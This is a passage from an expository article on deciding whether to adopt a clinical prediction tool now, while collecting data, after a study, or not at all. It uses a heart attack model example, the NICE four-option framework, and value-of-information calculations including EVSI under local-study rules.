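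In the heart attack example with the flat prior, recommending the model immediately gains about 130 true positives a year across the United States. But there is a 36% chance that a study of 1,000 patients would then support treating everyone, and the panel would have to withdraw the recommendation. If the study took a year, the panel should wait for it only if withdrawal would do more harm than losing about 360 true positives (130/0.36). With the bootstrap prior, immediate use gains about 1,600 true positives a year and the chance of a reversal is about 20%, so withdrawal would have to do more harm than losing 8,000.

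The cost of reversing a decision is a legitimate reason for caution, but a 95% confidence interval is a poor way to allow for it. A panel that relies on the interval requires the same certainty whether it is changing a number in an online calculator or asking hundreds of hospitals to install new software. A panel that estimates the cost can weigh it against the benefit patients would lose by waiting.

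The third premise is that research can continue after adoption. Glynn and Lomas point out that unconditional approval removes the incentive for further research. A company whose tool is in use has little to gain from a study that might show it does not work. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues found in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (2011) that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, had no credible way to enforce a promise of later research. Nobody thought it ethical to withdraw a treatment from patients merely because its manufacturer had not done a study, or believed that NICE would do so.

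Adopting a prediction tool makes some research on it easier and some harder. Once a hospital has installed the software, it can record every prediction automatically. But when clinicians prevent a predicted outcome by treating the patient, the tool looks worse than it is. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the predictions for a random share of patients, if an ethics committee agrees.

### Four options

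Claxton and colleagues set out four possible recommendations for NICE: approve a technology, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. For a prediction tool, these amount to using it now, using it while collecting data, waiting for a study, and rejecting it. They summarise the considerations in a checklist of seven questions, paraphrased here:

1. Does the technology offer good value on current evidence?
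2. Would adopting it involve significant costs that nobody could recover later?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could the research go ahead if the technology were approved?
5. Will time resolve other uncertainties, such as a future change in price?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approving the technology now greater than the costs?

They conclude that good expected value is necessary for approval but not sufficient, and that poor expected value does not always justify rejection, because research might still be worthwhile.

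The two-value example from the beginning shows how the choice depends on costs. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients a year currently treats everyone and could use the model for five years. Using the model would gain 35 true positives a year if its sensitivity is 90% and lose 22 if it is 60%. These are equally likely, so the average gain is 6.5 a year. A one-year study would show which sensitivity is correct, and the hospital would then use the model only if it was 90%, for an average gain of 17.5 in each of the remaining four years. The table gives the expected five-year total in true positives, after subtracting the costs of setting up the model and of the study. The set-up cost cannot be recovered.

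| | Set-up 5, study 60 | Set-up 5, study 10 | Set-up 50, study 10 | Set-up 150, study 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use now | 27.5 | 27.5 | −17.5 | −117.5 |
| Use while collecting data | 11.5 | 61.5 | 16.5 | −83.5 |
| Wait for the study | 7.5 | 57.5 | 35 | −10 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option | Use now | Use while collecting data | Wait | Reject |

Using the model without a study is best when the model is cheap to set up and the study would cost more than the value of the 44 true positives it could gain. ADNEX is in a similar position if a single national decision covers all centres, because the EVPI for that decision is about zero.

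If the study is also cheap, the hospital should use the model while collecting data. Its patients get the expected benefit in the first year, and if the result is bad, there is little to undo. With the flat prior, this case applies to a national panel considering the heart attack model, unless withdrawing a recommendation is very costly.

Waiting is best when set-up is expensive, because the hospital then pays for it only if the study supports using the model. Waiting may also be best when set-up costs little but adoption would prevent the research. In the second column, the choice would then be between using the model now for a gain of 27.5 and waiting for a gain of 57.5. The hospital should wait if the study would take less than about 2.7 years, even though the model is the best strategy on current evidence.

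Rejecting a model is right when even a favourable study result would not justify the set-up cost. In the last column, a model with a sensitivity of 90% would gain 140 true positives over the four years after the study, but its set-up cost is equivalent to 150, so the study could not change the decision. A poor expected result alone does not justify rejection. In the earlier example, the panel thought a low sensitivity was three times as likely as a high one, yet a sound study was valuable even though treating everyone was better on current evidence.

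A hospital may be able to reduce what it would lose from a bad result by renting the software by the month instead of buying it, or by trying it on one ward first. Claxton and colleagues show that when costs are irrecoverable or research has value, a technology must be cheaper to justify immediate approval than to offer good value on average. A discount does not always help, because even a free tool can harm patients. If a new version of the tool is due in a few months, waiting may be sensible even if no study is done in the meantime.

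### When an organisation requires a local study

For an organisation whose policy is not to use a tool without a local study, Sadatsafavi and colleagues measure EVSI from the default strategy.

In the heart attack example with the flat prior, the model is 0.00016 ahead of treating everyone. The value of a 1,000-patient study therefore rises from about 0.0010 to about 0.0012 per decision, or from 806 to roughly 930 true positives a year nationally. The additional 130 or so come from allowing the organisation to use a model that the evidence already favoured, not from better information.

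The rule therefore creates about 14% of the study's apparent value. With the bootstrap prior, which favours the model more strongly, the share was nearly 90%. This share increases as a tool looks better on existing evidence.

Which figure to use depends on who is deciding. A hospital that cannot change the rule should use the higher one, because its patients will not get the tool without a study. Whoever sets the rule should use the lower one, and should also count what patients lose during the study. A research funder comparing proposals should ask for both, because otherwise studies from the organisations with the strictest rules will seem the most valuable.

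The rule may still be worth having if it makes companies produce evidence that they otherwise would not. Claxton and colleagues argue that when a health service predictably restricts poorly supported technologies to research, manufacturers have a reason to do that research before launch. The rule can create this incentive by requiring good evidence from somewhere, without requiring a separate study at every hospital. The hospital with 400 heart attacks a year could not justify a 1,000-patient study even at the higher value, which is little more than 2 true positives over five years. If the rule required a local study, the hospital would never use the model, and its patients would lose about 4 true positives over the same period if the bootstrap estimate is right. The hospital could avoid that loss if the rule accepted a study from similar hospitals.
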